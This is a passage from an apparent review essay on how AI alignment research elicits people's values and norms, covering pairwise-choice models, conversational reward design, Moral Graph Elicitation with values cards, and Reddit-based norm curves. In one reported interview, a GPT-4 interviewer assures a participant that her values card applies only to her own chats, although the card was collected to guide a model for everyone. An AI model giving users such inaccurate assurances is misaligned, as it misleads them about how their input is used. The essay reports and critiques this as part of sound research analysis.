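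Participants seem to have followed the graphs and the explanation of the voting, though nobody tested whether they could predict what a model would do. The evidence on trust comes from people who had spent several sessions with the researchers, and eight of the original participants had dropped out by then. One donor said he found the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the people who built it. The study had no comparison group that received the same algorithm without helping to design it, so it can't separate the effect of participation from that of the researchers' friendly attention.

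### Pooling answers across people

Most people will not answer 50 questions. Visitors to the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars whose brakes have failed, typically judge 13 dilemmas in a session, deciding who should be spared in each. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes the outcomes by 18 features, such as whether a character is old, female or a doctor, and uses the logistic formula to predict the choice. The answers from one session cannot determine how much weight a person gives each of the 18 features, because many different sets of weights would fit them.

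Their solution was a hierarchical model, which assumes that people in a group resemble each other to some degree. It draws each person's weights from a normal distribution around the group's average:

w_i ~ Normal(w_group, Σ)

The matrix Σ describes how much people's weights differ on each feature and which weights tend to go together. If people who strongly favour infants usually favour pregnant women too, a person's answer about an infant also helps to estimate their weight for pregnancy. The software estimates the group's average weights, each person's weights and Σ at the same time.

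In effect, the model starts from the group's average and moves away from it as far as a person's answers justify. For example, the group's average weight for sparing a child might be 1.0, with a variance of 0.25 between people. One person's answers give an estimate of 2.0, but there are so few of them that the estimate has a variance of 1.0. In a simple normal model, each number counts in proportion to 1 divided by its variance, so the combined estimate is (4 × 1.0 + 1 × 2.0) / 5 = 1.2. If further answers left the person's estimate at 2.0 but reduced its variance to 0.1, the combined estimate would become (4 × 1.0 + 10 × 2.0) / 14 ≈ 1.7.

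Kim and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 respondents with 13 judgements each and tested their model on samples of 4 to 128 of them. They fitted the model to each person's first eight judgements and predicted the other five. The hierarchical model became more accurate as they added people. A model fitted to each person separately did not, because it used only that person's answers. The hierarchical model was also more accurate than models that used one set of weights for everybody, so the eight answers carried some information about individuals.

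Response times offer a further check on the model because the researchers had not used them to fit it. In 22,451 judgements by 1,727 people in the United States, respondents tended to take longer over dilemmas where the model gave a probability close to 50%. This is what one would expect if the model correctly identified the choices people found hard.

Pooling works less well for people who differ from the group. In the example, the model gave a weight of 1.2 to a person whose own answers suggested 2.0, and an assistant acting on that weight would mostly follow the group. Kim and colleagues call the group's average its "group norm", but it shows only what people tend to choose, not what they expect of each other.

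### Asking for reasons as well as choices

Some people don't want to choose either case, and a forced choice hides this. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2020) therefore allows four answers about each pair of people: treat them alike, treat A at least as well as B, treat B at least as well as A, or no constraint. The study asked 43 people such questions, using a dataset on criminal reoffending.

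Jung and colleagues turned each answer into a constraint on a classifier, rather than fitting moral weights. The classifier had to predict as accurately as possible without violating the constraints too badly. Suppose someone says B should fare at least as well as A, but the classifier gives A a favourable result 80% of the time and B only 50%. The gap is 30 percentage points, so with a tolerance of 10, the remaining 20 count as a violation. This method suits people who can recognise unfair treatment but couldn't write down a rule. Respondents differed greatly in what they considered fair and in how far their answers conflicted with accurate prediction, but the answers did not show why.

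*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) combined choices between cases with interviews. The study was modelled on a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses when deciding which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The 12 participants were eight social-work students, five of whom had worked as social workers, and four parents. For ethical reasons, the study excluded parents who had been involved with the county's child-welfare system. In video calls of about 90 minutes, participants thought aloud as they compared invented cases.

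Participants began with 14 fixed pairs, without seeing the algorithm's predictions. For each pair, they said whether both cases should get the same risk level or only one should count as high-risk. They then looked at random pairs with the predictions shown, ranked the features by importance, and examined how well the algorithm worked for different groups. None of this required technical knowledge.

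All 12 agreed on only one of the 14 pairs, in which one allegation was plainly more serious. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six participants put the younger child first and five wanted equal treatment. The interviews also showed that people compared cases in different ways:

- Some counted the points on each side. One student chose case A "because it's two to one".
- Some looked for a feature that decided the matter, such as the type of allegation, and ignored the rest.
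- Some pieced together a story about the child's situation and judged how dangerous it sounded.

A weighted sum can represent a count by giving every feature equal weight, and it can imitate a decisive feature by giving that feature more weight than all the others combined. It has more trouble with stories, where the meaning of one feature depends on another. For example, a student thought one case deserved a high-risk rating because the allegation was substance abuse by a parent and the child had no other parent. Separate weights for "substance abuse" and "one parent" would not capture her point, which was that nobody else was there to look after the child.

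The interviews also prevented a misreading of the answers about groups. Cheng and colleagues asked about three common definitions of fairness for attributes such as race and gender. "Unawareness" requires the algorithm to ignore the attribute, "statistical parity" requires it to rate the same share of each group as high-risk, and "equalized odds" requires it to have the same rates of false alarms and missed cases for each group. Equalized odds got 66.7% support, statistical parity 43.3% and unawareness 41.7%. But participants had understood the questions differently. One wanted similar rates across groups but could accept unequal ones, and answered "yes" to the question of parity because they took it to ask whether parity would be enough for fairness. Another also thought that similar rates would be ideal, but answered "no" because a fair algorithm need not have them. A model fitted to the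 yes-or-no answers would have treated these two people as disagreeing.

Cheng and colleagues needed 20.5 hours of recordings from 12 people to reach this understanding, and they did not turn it into a fitted model. They suggest using the pairwise answers as constraints, as Jung and colleagues did, but this would again leave out most of the reasons. Participants also found it hard to compare cases that differed in several features. Removing those cases would make the task easier but the model less useful, because they provide information about trade-offs.

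### When different weights fit the same choices

As with the lecturer's refusals, a person's choices between pairs may fit several explanations, even if she answers carefully and consistently. Suppose that in every pair of pantries, a poverty rate 10 points higher goes with a median income $8,000 lower. A weight of 0.08 per point of poverty then adds 0.8 to the poorer pantry's score. So does a weight of 0.04 per point together with 0.05 for every $1,000 less income, because 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The two models predict the same choices, but the first implies that she cares only about poverty, while the second implies that she also cares about income. The Food Rescue data had a milder version of this problem. The pairs were random, but the researchers had excluded improbable combinations such as high income with high poverty, which would have helped to separate the two weights.

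Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, studied the problem with simulated people who play the ultimatum game. One player demands part of a sum, here 1,000, and the other accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. The simulated player's demand is a weighted average of what her own values favour, a balance of wealth and fairness, and what she takes to be the norm, judging by the demands that others have accepted or rejected:

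demand = weight × demand from values + (1 − weight) × demand from norm

In the following invented example, the norm is 500 and three quite different players all demand 600. The last column gives their answers to a counterfactual question, "What would you demand if the norm were 700?"

| Demand from values | Weight on values | Actual demand | Demand if the norm were 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1.0 | 600 | 600 |
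| 625 | 0.8 | 600 | 640 |
| 700 | 0.5 | 600 | 700 |

The first player ignores the norm, and the third gives it as much weight as her own values. Only the counterfactual question distinguishes them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compared asking such questions with playing more rounds, in which the software accepted or rejected demands in order to explore new situations. Both methods made the estimates more certain, but the questions required fewer interactions.

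The simulated players used the same formula to answer hypothetical questions as to make their actual demands. Real people may not know what they would do under another norm, or may give the answer that makes them look good. So while the simulation supports choosing questions that distinguish between rival explanations, it doesn't show that people's answers to "what if" questions are reliable.

### The designer chooses the features

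Like any scoring function, these models are limited to the features that someone included. Lee and colleagues took their factors from earlier interviews with people involved in the food charity, and kept those that came up most often and had reliable data. The interviewees also cared about how quickly an organisation could hand out its food, but this is not among the factors. The researchers deliberately left out the type of organisation because it could hint at the clients' race, gender or age and provoke prejudiced answers. That decision is defensible, but it meant that participants could not express a preference for, say, children's programmes over animal shelters.

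The problem can outlast the original study because other researchers reuse the data. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) tests its methods on the choices of 19 Food Rescue participants. It also uses about 400 choices from each respondent between kidney patients described by five features: elderly dependents, years of life gained, obesity, weekly working hours and years of waiting. Yet according to earlier research cited in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), many people also consider a patient's criminal record morally relevant. No weights on the five features can express that view. Perhaps a hospital should refuse to act on that view, but then someone should make and defend the decision openly. If the designer leaves out criminal record, the model makes it look as though people never cared about it.

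In interviews for the 2025 study, participants explained their choices for three pairs of patients, which gave them a chance to name what was missing. Several of Cheng's participants did this, including one who pointed out that a family may receive public assistance for many reasons, some of which protect a child while others suggest that the family is struggling.

Lee and colleagues' remedy is instead to leave the final decision to a dispatcher. The software shows the twelve highest-ranked recipients, and the dispatcher can take account of information the software doesn't have, for example that one organisation loves peaches and bakes pies with them. Participants liked this arrangement. However, it gives the power to correct the model to the charity's staff, who already have the most votes, and not to a volunteer or recipient who thinks a factor is missing.

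### Thresholds and exceptions

In a weighted sum, enough of one good thing can make up for any amount of a bad one. With the weights of −0.2 and 0.08 from the first example, a pantry 20 miles farther away scores higher if its neighbourhood is more than 50 points poorer. A volunteer who will not drive beyond a certain distance, whatever the need, doesn't weigh the factors this way. In many of the rules that Food Rescue participants wrote, a factor similarly made no difference up to some level and then counted a lot.

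The usual reply is that a designer can add a feature for the exception, such as "more than 30 minutes away", with a large negative weight. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, developed a systematic way to find such features. They fitted a weighted sum and a neural network, which can learn exceptions by itself, to about 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions in which the car had to spare one of two groups of pedestrians. They then looked for dilemmas where the network predicted people's decisions much better than the weighted sum did.

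One choice the weighted sum mispredicted was between a pregnant woman crossing illegally and a cat crossing legally, when the car had to swerve to save the woman. It predicted that 41% of people would save her, but 78% did. Its penalties for crossing illegally and for making the car swerve together outweighed the weight it gave to saving a human. People evidently set both concerns aside when the other victim was an animal. Agrawal and colleagues added six features that mark the type of dilemma, including humans against animals and old against young. Accuracy on held-out decisions rose from 76.3% to 77.1%, close to the network's 77.4%.

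Exceptions therefore don't necessarily rule out a weighted sum, although accounting for one tends to reveal another. After adding the new features, the researchers found that people often didn't favour humans over animals when all the humans were criminals. The small differences in accuracy understate how badly a model can fail on particular cases, because most dilemmas involve no exception. These models also give the same prediction for everyone, so disagreement between people limits their accuracy. If 78% of people save the woman, a model that correctly predicts the majority's choice is still wrong about the other 22%.

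This method needs a great many answers. The neural network outperformed the weighted sum only on large datasets, and its performance levelled off at more than 100,000 decisions. With the 50 or 100 answers that one person can give, software is unlikely to find her exceptions, which may be why the weighted sum did best at Food Rescue.

Two of the charity's volunteers may illustrate the problem. Their learned models correctly predicted their choices in only 56% and 68% of the new pairs, while the rules they wrote did so in 80% and 88%. The volunteers can't have been answering at random, or their rules would have predicted poorly too. Either they had changed their minds since training the learned models, or they were following rules that a weighted sum could not represent.

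## How are values drawn out in conversation and written into a model?

The two Food Rescue volunteers whose learned models predicted them badly could still state their rules when someone asked. Pairwise choices don't let people do this, but in a conversation a person can name a factor the designer never thought of, explain an exception, or say that she has changed her mind. The drawback is that someone has to interview each person and turn the answers into a model. A large language model can take over both jobs by asking the questions and applying the answers to new cases. Researchers have used one to model what a single person means by "respect", and another to combine the values of 500 people.

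### A conversation about respect

In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law used a simple computer game set on a 6 × 6 grid with apples, garbage and four orchards. A blue agent (a program that moves and acts) owns one orchard, and three grey agents own the others. The blue agent earns points for apples and nothing for garbage. People watch it and judge whether it behaves respectfully. They may well disagree about whether crossing a neighbour's orchard is respectful, or whether picking up the neighbour's garbage makes up for taking an apple.

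The system starts with more than 1,000 recorded runs of the game. It clusters similar runs and picks the most typical one from each cluster, so that a handful of examples covers very different behaviour. The person watches these one at a time and, for each, writes one to three sentences on whether the agent acted respectfully and why.

A language model then reads her answers and a text version of each run, in which letters on a grid mark the agents, apples and garbage. It guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others. For example, it might write that she seems to care whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and that she could also consider whether it steals apples or helps with the garbage. She replies whether the guess is right and whether the suggested features matter to her. If this changes her idea of respect, she can judge the same runs again.

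Next, the system looks for runs that it can't yet classify with confidence. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, a later version of the same work, define the uncertainty about a run as

U = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

Here the two p's are the probabilities that the language model gives to each label. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an uncertainty of 0.02, while 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.90, which is high enough that the system asks the person about that run and adds her explanation to the record of the conversation. In principle this continues until no run is too uncertain, but to save time the researchers let each participant repeat each stage only once.

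The finished reward model is a language model that receives a description of the game, the whole conversation and a new run, and returns 1 if the run fits the participant's idea of respect and 0 if it doesn't. None of its weights are fitted to the participant. Because it reads the entire run, it can apply criteria that depend on the order of events. For example, some participants cared whether the agent picked up garbage before it took an apple, and some thought it acceptable to enter an orchard whose owner had trespassed first.

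### How well the conversation predicted people's judgements

Twenty-one people from the University of Waterloo in Canada took part in the study of respect. They talked to the system for 16 minutes on average and then labelled 50 runs. In a second study, nine people from the same university discussed Moral Machine dilemmas with the system and then decided 50 of them. The researchers used 30 of each person's labels to train ordinary neural networks for comparison, and tested every model on the other 20.

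For the game, they measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on the respectful runs and its accuracy on the disrespectful ones. If 80% of the runs are respectful, a model that labels every run respectful has a plain accuracy of 80% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing at random.

| | Respect in the game (balanced accuracy) | Self-driving car (plain accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
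| Language model, full conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Language model, without the reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on the person's own 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |
| Agreement between participants (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.34 | 0.46 |

For respect, a conversation about a few examples was more useful than 30 labels. For the car, the network trained on the person's own labels was 14 points more accurate than the conversation, even though a caption in the 2024 paper describes the conversational system as consistently better. The networks had an easier task because someone had already picked out the relevant features. They received each dilemma as 26 numbers for details such as who would die and who was crossing illegally. When the researchers trained personal networks on pictures of the dilemmas instead, accuracy fell to 67%, about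 the same as the conversation achieved. Conversation therefore seems most useful when nobody has a list of the relevant features and each person can give only a few answers.

How much people differ also matters. From the conversations, the researchers identified 12 features that people used to judge respect. One participant considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each. Only one pair of participants used exactly the same set. The paper reports a kappa of 0.34 in its results and 0.23 in its discussion. Either figure means that people agreed somewhat more than they would by chance.

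The researchers also argue that people's ideas of respect must differ substantially, because the collective network did no better than guessing even with 630 labels. That conclusion is too strong, because the network may have had too few examples to learn from. If people agree more than chance, a network that had learned the majority's view should have done better than guessing. But everyone labelled the same 50 runs, so the 630 labels covered at most 50 different examples.

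In interviews, many participants said their idea of respect had changed. They had begun with something simple, such as staying in one's own orchard, and refined it as they saw more examples or read the system's suggestions. Seven of the 21 went back to judge the first runs again. One person said the suggestions had not changed their mind. In the car study, only one of nine went back. Another participant noticed that they needed new factors when the first ones didn't separate the two groups, and a third decided three or four of the hardest cases on "vibes".

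These changes make it harder to interpret the advantage of reflection, which was 9 points for respect (95% interval 5 to 13) and 12 for the car (4 to 27). Participants labelled the test cases after the conversation, but according to the 2024 paper, the comparison model used only the explanations they had given before any reflection. If the system's question about garbage persuaded someone that garbage matters, the full model's input would include her new view, while the comparison model's would include only the old one. The advantage may have arisen because reflection helped people express what they already thought, or because it changed what they thought. A group that labelled the test cases without ever seeing the suggestions would have helped to distinguish the two.

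The 2025 version does not settle the question, because it reports on the same 30 people. It also describes the system differently. Blair and colleagues write that the comparison model did see examples from the uncertainty stage and that the language model was GPT-3.5, whereas the 2024 paper names GPT-4 Turbo for the reflection. Both language models are now old. A current one might read the grids better, but it might also make more persuasive suggestions.

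### From an interview to a values card

A personal model of respect may be enough for someone's own assistant, but a chatbot with millions of users needs a way to combine their values. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman propose one called Moral Graph Elicitation. A chatbot interviews people about what matters in a situation, and the participants then judge which of the resulting values are wiser. OpenAI supported the work.

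The interviews use the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion expresses a value, because she cares about intimacy for its own sake and about opening hours only as a means to having the dinner.

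The interviewer finds such criteria by asking what a person pays attention to when making a choice. Klingefjord and colleagues call each answer an attentional policy. They define a value as a set of attentional policies that people often use together in a certain kind of choice and consider part of living well. A values card lists these policies under a title and a one-line summary. One card from the study, "Igniting Curiosity", lists what ChatGPT should look for: moments when the user's eyes light up with interest, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions.

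This is much more specific than a single word. Two people who both say they value honesty would get different cards if one attends to the limits of her evidence and the other to how a listener could misunderstand her.

Each participant in the study chose one of three messages that a user might send to ChatGPT:

- a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what she should do;
- a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer;
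- someone asks what weapons the rioters of January 6th used.

After the participant said what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, a chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed her. It usually began by asking what she paid attention to in similar choices. If she answered with a rule or a slogan, it could ask what good thing the rule was meant to protect. If that didn't help, it could ask for a story from her own life or about someone she admired. It then wrote a card, which she could change until she was satisfied. 97% of participants ended up with a card.

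The software also merged duplicate cards. When it matched a new card to an existing one, the participant saw the existing card and reported how well it represented what she cared about. Ninety-five percent of participants felt that the merged card represented them well.

### Which card is wiser?

Klingefjord and colleagues ask for comparisons between cards instead of counting how many people support each one. They argue that people's values improve with experience, so a count would favour the average view over the view of those who have learned the most. They define value A as wiser than value B in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there. This could be because A clarifies what was important about B, or because it balances B with something else that matters.

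Few people could apply this definition directly, so GPT-4 writes stories about fictional people who used to choose by one card and now choose by another. Participants read three stories and judge whether the person in each became wiser. If most agree that the person did, the software draws a link from the first card to the second. *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), the Meaning Alignment Institute's early account of the study, explains that the software discards a link if a substantial minority thinks the change went the wrong way, or if participants' answers are too evenly spread. Edelman and Klingefjord both work at the institute.

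The parenting question produced cards about instilling discipline, igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. Suppose ten people read a story in which a parent moves from discipline to curiosity, and eight say the parent became wiser, which creates a link between the two cards. Ten others read a story about moving from curiosity to family, but four say yes, three say no and three are unsure, so there is no link. The vote counts are invented, but the outcome matches the study. Participants thought curiosity got at the sense of achievement that had been the purpose of discipline all along. They saw the step from curiosity to family as a change of subject rather than a gain in wisdom.

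The cards are then ranked by PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to order web pages. A card's score is

score = b + 0.85 × (sum of the scores of all cards that link to it)

where b is the same for every card and makes the scores add up to 1. (If a card links to several others, it divides its contribution equally among them.) No card links to discipline or family, so each scores b. Curiosity scores b + 0.85b = 1.85b. The total is 3.85b, which makes b about 0.26.

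The last column below shows what would happen if readers had also accepted the story about moving from curiosity to family. Family would then score b + 0.85 × 1.85b ≈ 2.57b.

| Card | Discipline → curiosity only | With curiosity → family added |
|---|---|---|
| Instilling discipline | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Igniting curiosity | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Healthy family environment | 0.26 | 0.47 |

With both links, the family card ranks first, although nobody compared it with the discipline card. It gets credit for being judged wiser than a card that was itself judged wiser than another. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to asking everyone for the best person they know and then following the chain of referrals. The method works only if judgements of wisdom carry over from link to link, which they say needs more research.

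Discipline and family are tied in the middle column, although readers found discipline less wise than curiosity and never found family less wise than any other card. This is because PageRank raises a card's score for incoming links but doesn't lower it for outgoing ones.

### What 500 Americans made of it

The study recruited 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants typically finished in 15 minutes. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links, with one small loop in which the judgements of which value was wiser ran in a circle. In the institute's early account, disagreement about which way a link should point eliminated only 2 of 71 possible links.

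Afterwards, 89.1% of participants said they felt well represented by the process. The researchers also showed each participant their own card beside one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise. 89% agreed that their card had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, the researchers describe this result as 89% of people endorsing the wiser card ahead of their own. That is a stronger claim, since a person can think their card's position is fair and still prefer their own value. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants.

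For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two consultations of 300 people each on Polis, a website where participants vote on short statements written by others. Anthropic, another AI company, had used Polis to collect principles for a chatbot. The moral graph got higher ratings than Polis on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy. But its participants had also been personally interviewed about what mattered to them, which people may enjoy however their answers are used, so the comparison can't separate the appeal of the graph from that of the interview.

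The evidence that the graph finds wisdom is weaker. In 60 of the interviews about abortion, the participant mentioned having had or considered one. These participants most often produced the card "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22% of those interviews. As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this card rose to the top of the ranking by PageRank but slipped slightly in the ranking by vote count. This is consistent with experience counting for more than popularity, but it is only one card on one question, and having faced a decision doesn't by itself make someone an expert on how others should face it.

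Klingefjord and colleagues also wanted values that would apply beyond the question that produced them. They showed participants cards from the question they had chosen and from other questions, and asked which would be wise to apply to the chosen one. People picked cards from other questions about as often as cards from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the times they saw them). This could mean that the values generalise well, but the software had selected cards that resembled the participant's own, and a vague card could fit several questions.

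### The case for "thick" models

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems, companies and public institutions should share "thick models of value", and uses the values card as its main worked example. These models have a built-in structure for what values are and how they relate to each other. The paper contrasts them with the two usual ways of representing values, as preferences or as plain text.

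A utility function gives every outcome a number, and a preference ordering ranks outcomes from best to worst. In either form, the lecturer's refusals look the same whether she acted on principle or feared her head of department. A social media company has this problem on a large scale, because its records of people's clicks don't distinguish an interest from a compulsion. Economists have tried to correct for this, such as by excluding choices people made while addicted. But someone must then decide what counts as addiction, which can't be determined from the preferences alone.

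An ordering also leaves out people's reasons. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another ranks them the other way round, the model represents this as a difference in taste. But the groups might be able to argue about it, because one thinks free speech is needed to find the truth and the other thinks some speech destroys people's dignity. Edelman and colleagues add that individual preferences represent norms poorly. People applaud at the end of a concert because that is how people show appreciation there, which is hard to express as a private liking for clapping.

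Plain text can contain reasons, but it is too loose to settle how a model should act. Suppose a chatbot is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could help her pass by giving the answers, help her learn by refusing, or explain the ideas without solving the problems. The instruction permits all of these. If the chatbot chooses badly, its developers can't easily tell which word it misinterpreted, and adding "but be safe" may have effects they didn't foresee. People can also write anything in plain text, so "Family Values" might summarise a considered view about raising children or only show which party someone supports.

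A thick model restricts the form of a value but not its content, much as grammar restricts the structure of sentences but not their topics. Edelman and colleagues describe several possible restrictions. A model can require that values concern what makes a life go well and not just the means to it, as a values card does. It can include a norm only if a community practises it. It can select considerations that remain good from many people's points of view, such as honesty. Or it can require each new value to improve on an older one, as in a moral graph.

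The lecturer's card might list "whether the student could have planned for this" and "what I have allowed others in the same position" (an invented example). An assistant with this card could see why her earlier refusals don't apply to a sudden death in the family. The lecturer could also check and correct the card, which would be difficult with a long list of past decisions.

None of this shows that the card would predict her decisions better, and the conversational model of respect gives some reason to doubt it. That model stores the whole conversation as ordinary text, with no theory of what a value is, yet it did better than a network trained on 30 labels. Nobody has yet taken the same interviews and compared the predictions of a model that uses cards with those of a model that uses only the transcripts. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as still mostly theoretical,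 with few implementations.

### Whose theory, and whose words?

One objection is that a method can't be neutral about values if it starts from a particular philosophy of what they are. Klingefjord and colleagues say that many conflicts of value are illusory, because people put forward slogans, and the values behind them may not conflict. The interviewer steers people away from slogans, so some of the agreement between Republicans and Democrats comes from the definition of a value and not from the participants.

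In one interview printed in the paper, for example, a woman answered the question about abortion by saying that the girl should do what Jesus would want, and that abortion is murder. Her interview ended with a card called "Religious Adherence". The winning card on religion in the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a reduction in ideology, but someone who believes that scripture overrides her conscience might see it as a rival view winning over hers.

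Edelman and colleagues reply that every method depends on a theory. To learn from a person's preferences whether she values integrity, a researcher has to choose which preferences to ask about, such as whether she would tell a hurtful truth or keep a promise under pressure. The researcher can't choose them without already having some idea of what integrity is. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks preferences are neutral, and the problem of missing features in pairwise models supports it, but it isn't an argument for Taylor's theory in particular. Repeating the interviews with a different definition of value and comparing the two graphs would show how much the graph depends on the definition.

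The same interview illustrates a second worry, that the chatbot attributes to people things they didn't say. The woman's card lists "feelings of loyalty and blessing", but she had mentioned neither. She had talked about how scared she was when she once thought she was pregnant, and about considering how others would feel, but the card includes neither. She said the card was exactly right as long as the user was a Christian, because encouraging people in another religion would violate her own faith. The chatbot assured her that the card would apply only to its conversations with her, but the project was collecting cards to guide a model for everyone. She objected again, the chatbot repeated its assurance, and she accepted the card "only with fellow Christians". The transcript ends without a revised card.

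This is one interview out of 500, so it doesn't show how often such things happened. Participants were free to edit their cards, and nearly everyone felt well represented, but people may approve a fluent summary of their views without noticing what it adds or leaves out. Edelman and colleagues raise a similar objection to plain text, warning that after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to separate what users would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. Interviews for values cards are long conversations too, and *Full-Stack Alignment* lists the difference between moral assistance and subtle manipulation as an open question. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) provides evidence that the risk is more than theoretical.

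Asking people to choose between their own profile and another, without telling them which is which, would be a harder test than asking whether they like their card. Yun and colleagues used such blind comparisons in a 2026 study in which a language model inferred people's values from casual chats. Participants compared three pairs of charts showing different value profiles, and rated how much each of the AI's unlabelled replies to five scenarios sounded like them.

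The judgements of wisdom are also hard to interpret, because GPT-4 writes the stories so that the change looks like a gain in wisdom. In the story about discipline and curiosity, the narrator realises that he had wanted achievement and personal growth all along, and that curiosity can be a stronger source of both. A reader who says he became wiser may be responding to the value or to the way the story presents it. Even a poor argument might persuade readers, since *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that the chatbot's advice influenced people whether or not it gave a reason. Few links were contested, which could mean that participants largely agree about wisdom or that they find most well-told stories convincing.

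Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They defend the stories by comparing them to public deliberation, where citizens hear each other's reasons before they vote, but say more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' interviews. That would remove GPT-4's inventions, though some participants tell better stories than others. A more direct test would be to give half the readers a story about moving from discipline to curiosity, and the other half an equally good story about moving from curiosity to discipline. If most readers in both groups said the person had become wiser, that would suggest they were responding to the story rather than judging which value is wiser.

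No second moral graph has appeared to settle these questions. In 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute planned to extend the process from 3 questions to 100, recruit participants around the world and train a version of ChatGPT on the result. According to the 2024 paper, training on a larger graph was under way. In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues still relied on the original 500 Americans and listed larger, more diverse populations as an open problem. The posts listed on the institute's newsletter in April 2026 cover topics such as the economy after advanced AI and the character of AI models, and none has a title announcing a new graph. The people who called the process fair had therefore never used a chatbot trained on its result. The institute expected satisfaction to fall once a graph had real consequences that some of them disliked.

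## How are a community's norms modelled, and who confirms them?

The lecturer can say what she values, but she can't confirm on her own what her department expects of her. She may believe her colleagues disapprove of late extensions when each of them would grant one but assumes the others wouldn't. A norm model therefore needs evidence from many members of a group, and more than one of them needs to check it.

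### What people do and what they approve of

A descriptive norm is what members of a group usually do, and an approval norm is what they think a person in that situation should do. The two often coincide, but they can differ. For example, most lecturers in a department might answer students' emails at midnight even though hardly any of them think a colleague should. Software trained on their sent mail would reproduce the habit, and its designers could easily mistake it for an obligation. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition of a norm that requires people both to expect others to follow the rule and to believe that others think it should be followed.

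The data a researcher needs depends on which kind of norm they are studying. Sent emails and posted comments are evidence of descriptive norms, while ratings, votes and statements such as "it is rude to interrupt" are evidence of approval. Nearly all the methods below rely on evidence of approval.

### The return potential model

In 1966 the psychologist Jay Jackson proposed drawing a norm as a curve. The horizontal axis shows how much of a behaviour someone displays, and the vertical axis shows how much approval or disapproval they can expect from the group (the "return"). The model suits behaviour, such as bluntness, that people can show too little or too much of.

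Suppose four members of the lecturer's department rate five possible comments on a colleague's flawed draft, from −3 (strong disapproval) to +3 (strong approval). All the numbers are invented.

| Comment, from least to most blunt | Four ratings | Mean | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Lovely, nothing to add" | −2, −1, −1, 0 | −1.00 | 2 |
| 2. "You might look at section 3 again" | 0, 1, 1, 2 | +1.00 | 2 |
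| 3. "Section 3 doesn't convince me yet" | 1, 2, 2, 3 | +2.00 | 2 |
| 4. "Section 3 is wrong" | −2, −1, 2, 3 | +0.50 | 5 |
| 5. "Section 3 is rubbish" | −3, −3, −3, −2 | −2.75 | 1 |

The curve peaks at the third comment, which is the ideal amount of bluntness. The tolerable range is the part of the curve above zero, from the second comment to the fourth. Agreement around the curve, which Jackson called crystallisation, is high except at the fourth comment, where half the department approves and half doesn't. A newcomer who knew only the mean of +0.50 would expect mild approval for "Section 3 is wrong" but would annoy two colleagues out of four.

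The curve also shows how much the group cares. The norm's intensity is the average distance of the means from zero, here (1 + 1 + 2 + 0.5 + 2.75) / 5 = 1.45. In a department where nobody minded how colleagues phrased their comments, intensity would be close to 0. The means add up to 3.5 − 3.75 = −0.25, so this department punishes the wrong tone slightly more than it rewards the right one.

All of this concerns approval. Finding the descriptive norm would require counting the comments that colleagues actually write. They might mostly write the second kind, which is more timid than the department would like.

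### A curve made from votes

Jackson's model needs ratings for every amount of the behaviour, including amounts that people rarely show. Park, Li and colleagues (2024), in *VALUESCOPE*, tried to get the curve from Reddit, where members of communities called subreddits vote comments up or down. They studied six qualities of comments (politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and length) in 13 subreddits on gender, politics, science and finance.

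For the horizontal axis, the researchers measured how formal or sarcastic each comment was. GPT-4 compared pairs of comments and picked the more formal one, and the researchers trained a small classifier on its answers. A comment's score is the share of comparisons it wins. For length, they counted characters. For the vertical axis, they trained a separate model for each subreddit to predict a comment's upvotes minus its downvotes from its text, the title of the post and the time. Given two comments, the best version correctly predicted which had more net upvotes 73.9% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

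A comment may be popular because it is funny or early rather than formal. To separate these influences, the method uses a language model to rewrite each comment in five versions that differ in only one quality. In the paper's example, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted vote from 2 to 5, so the method attributes the gain of 3 to the extra formality.

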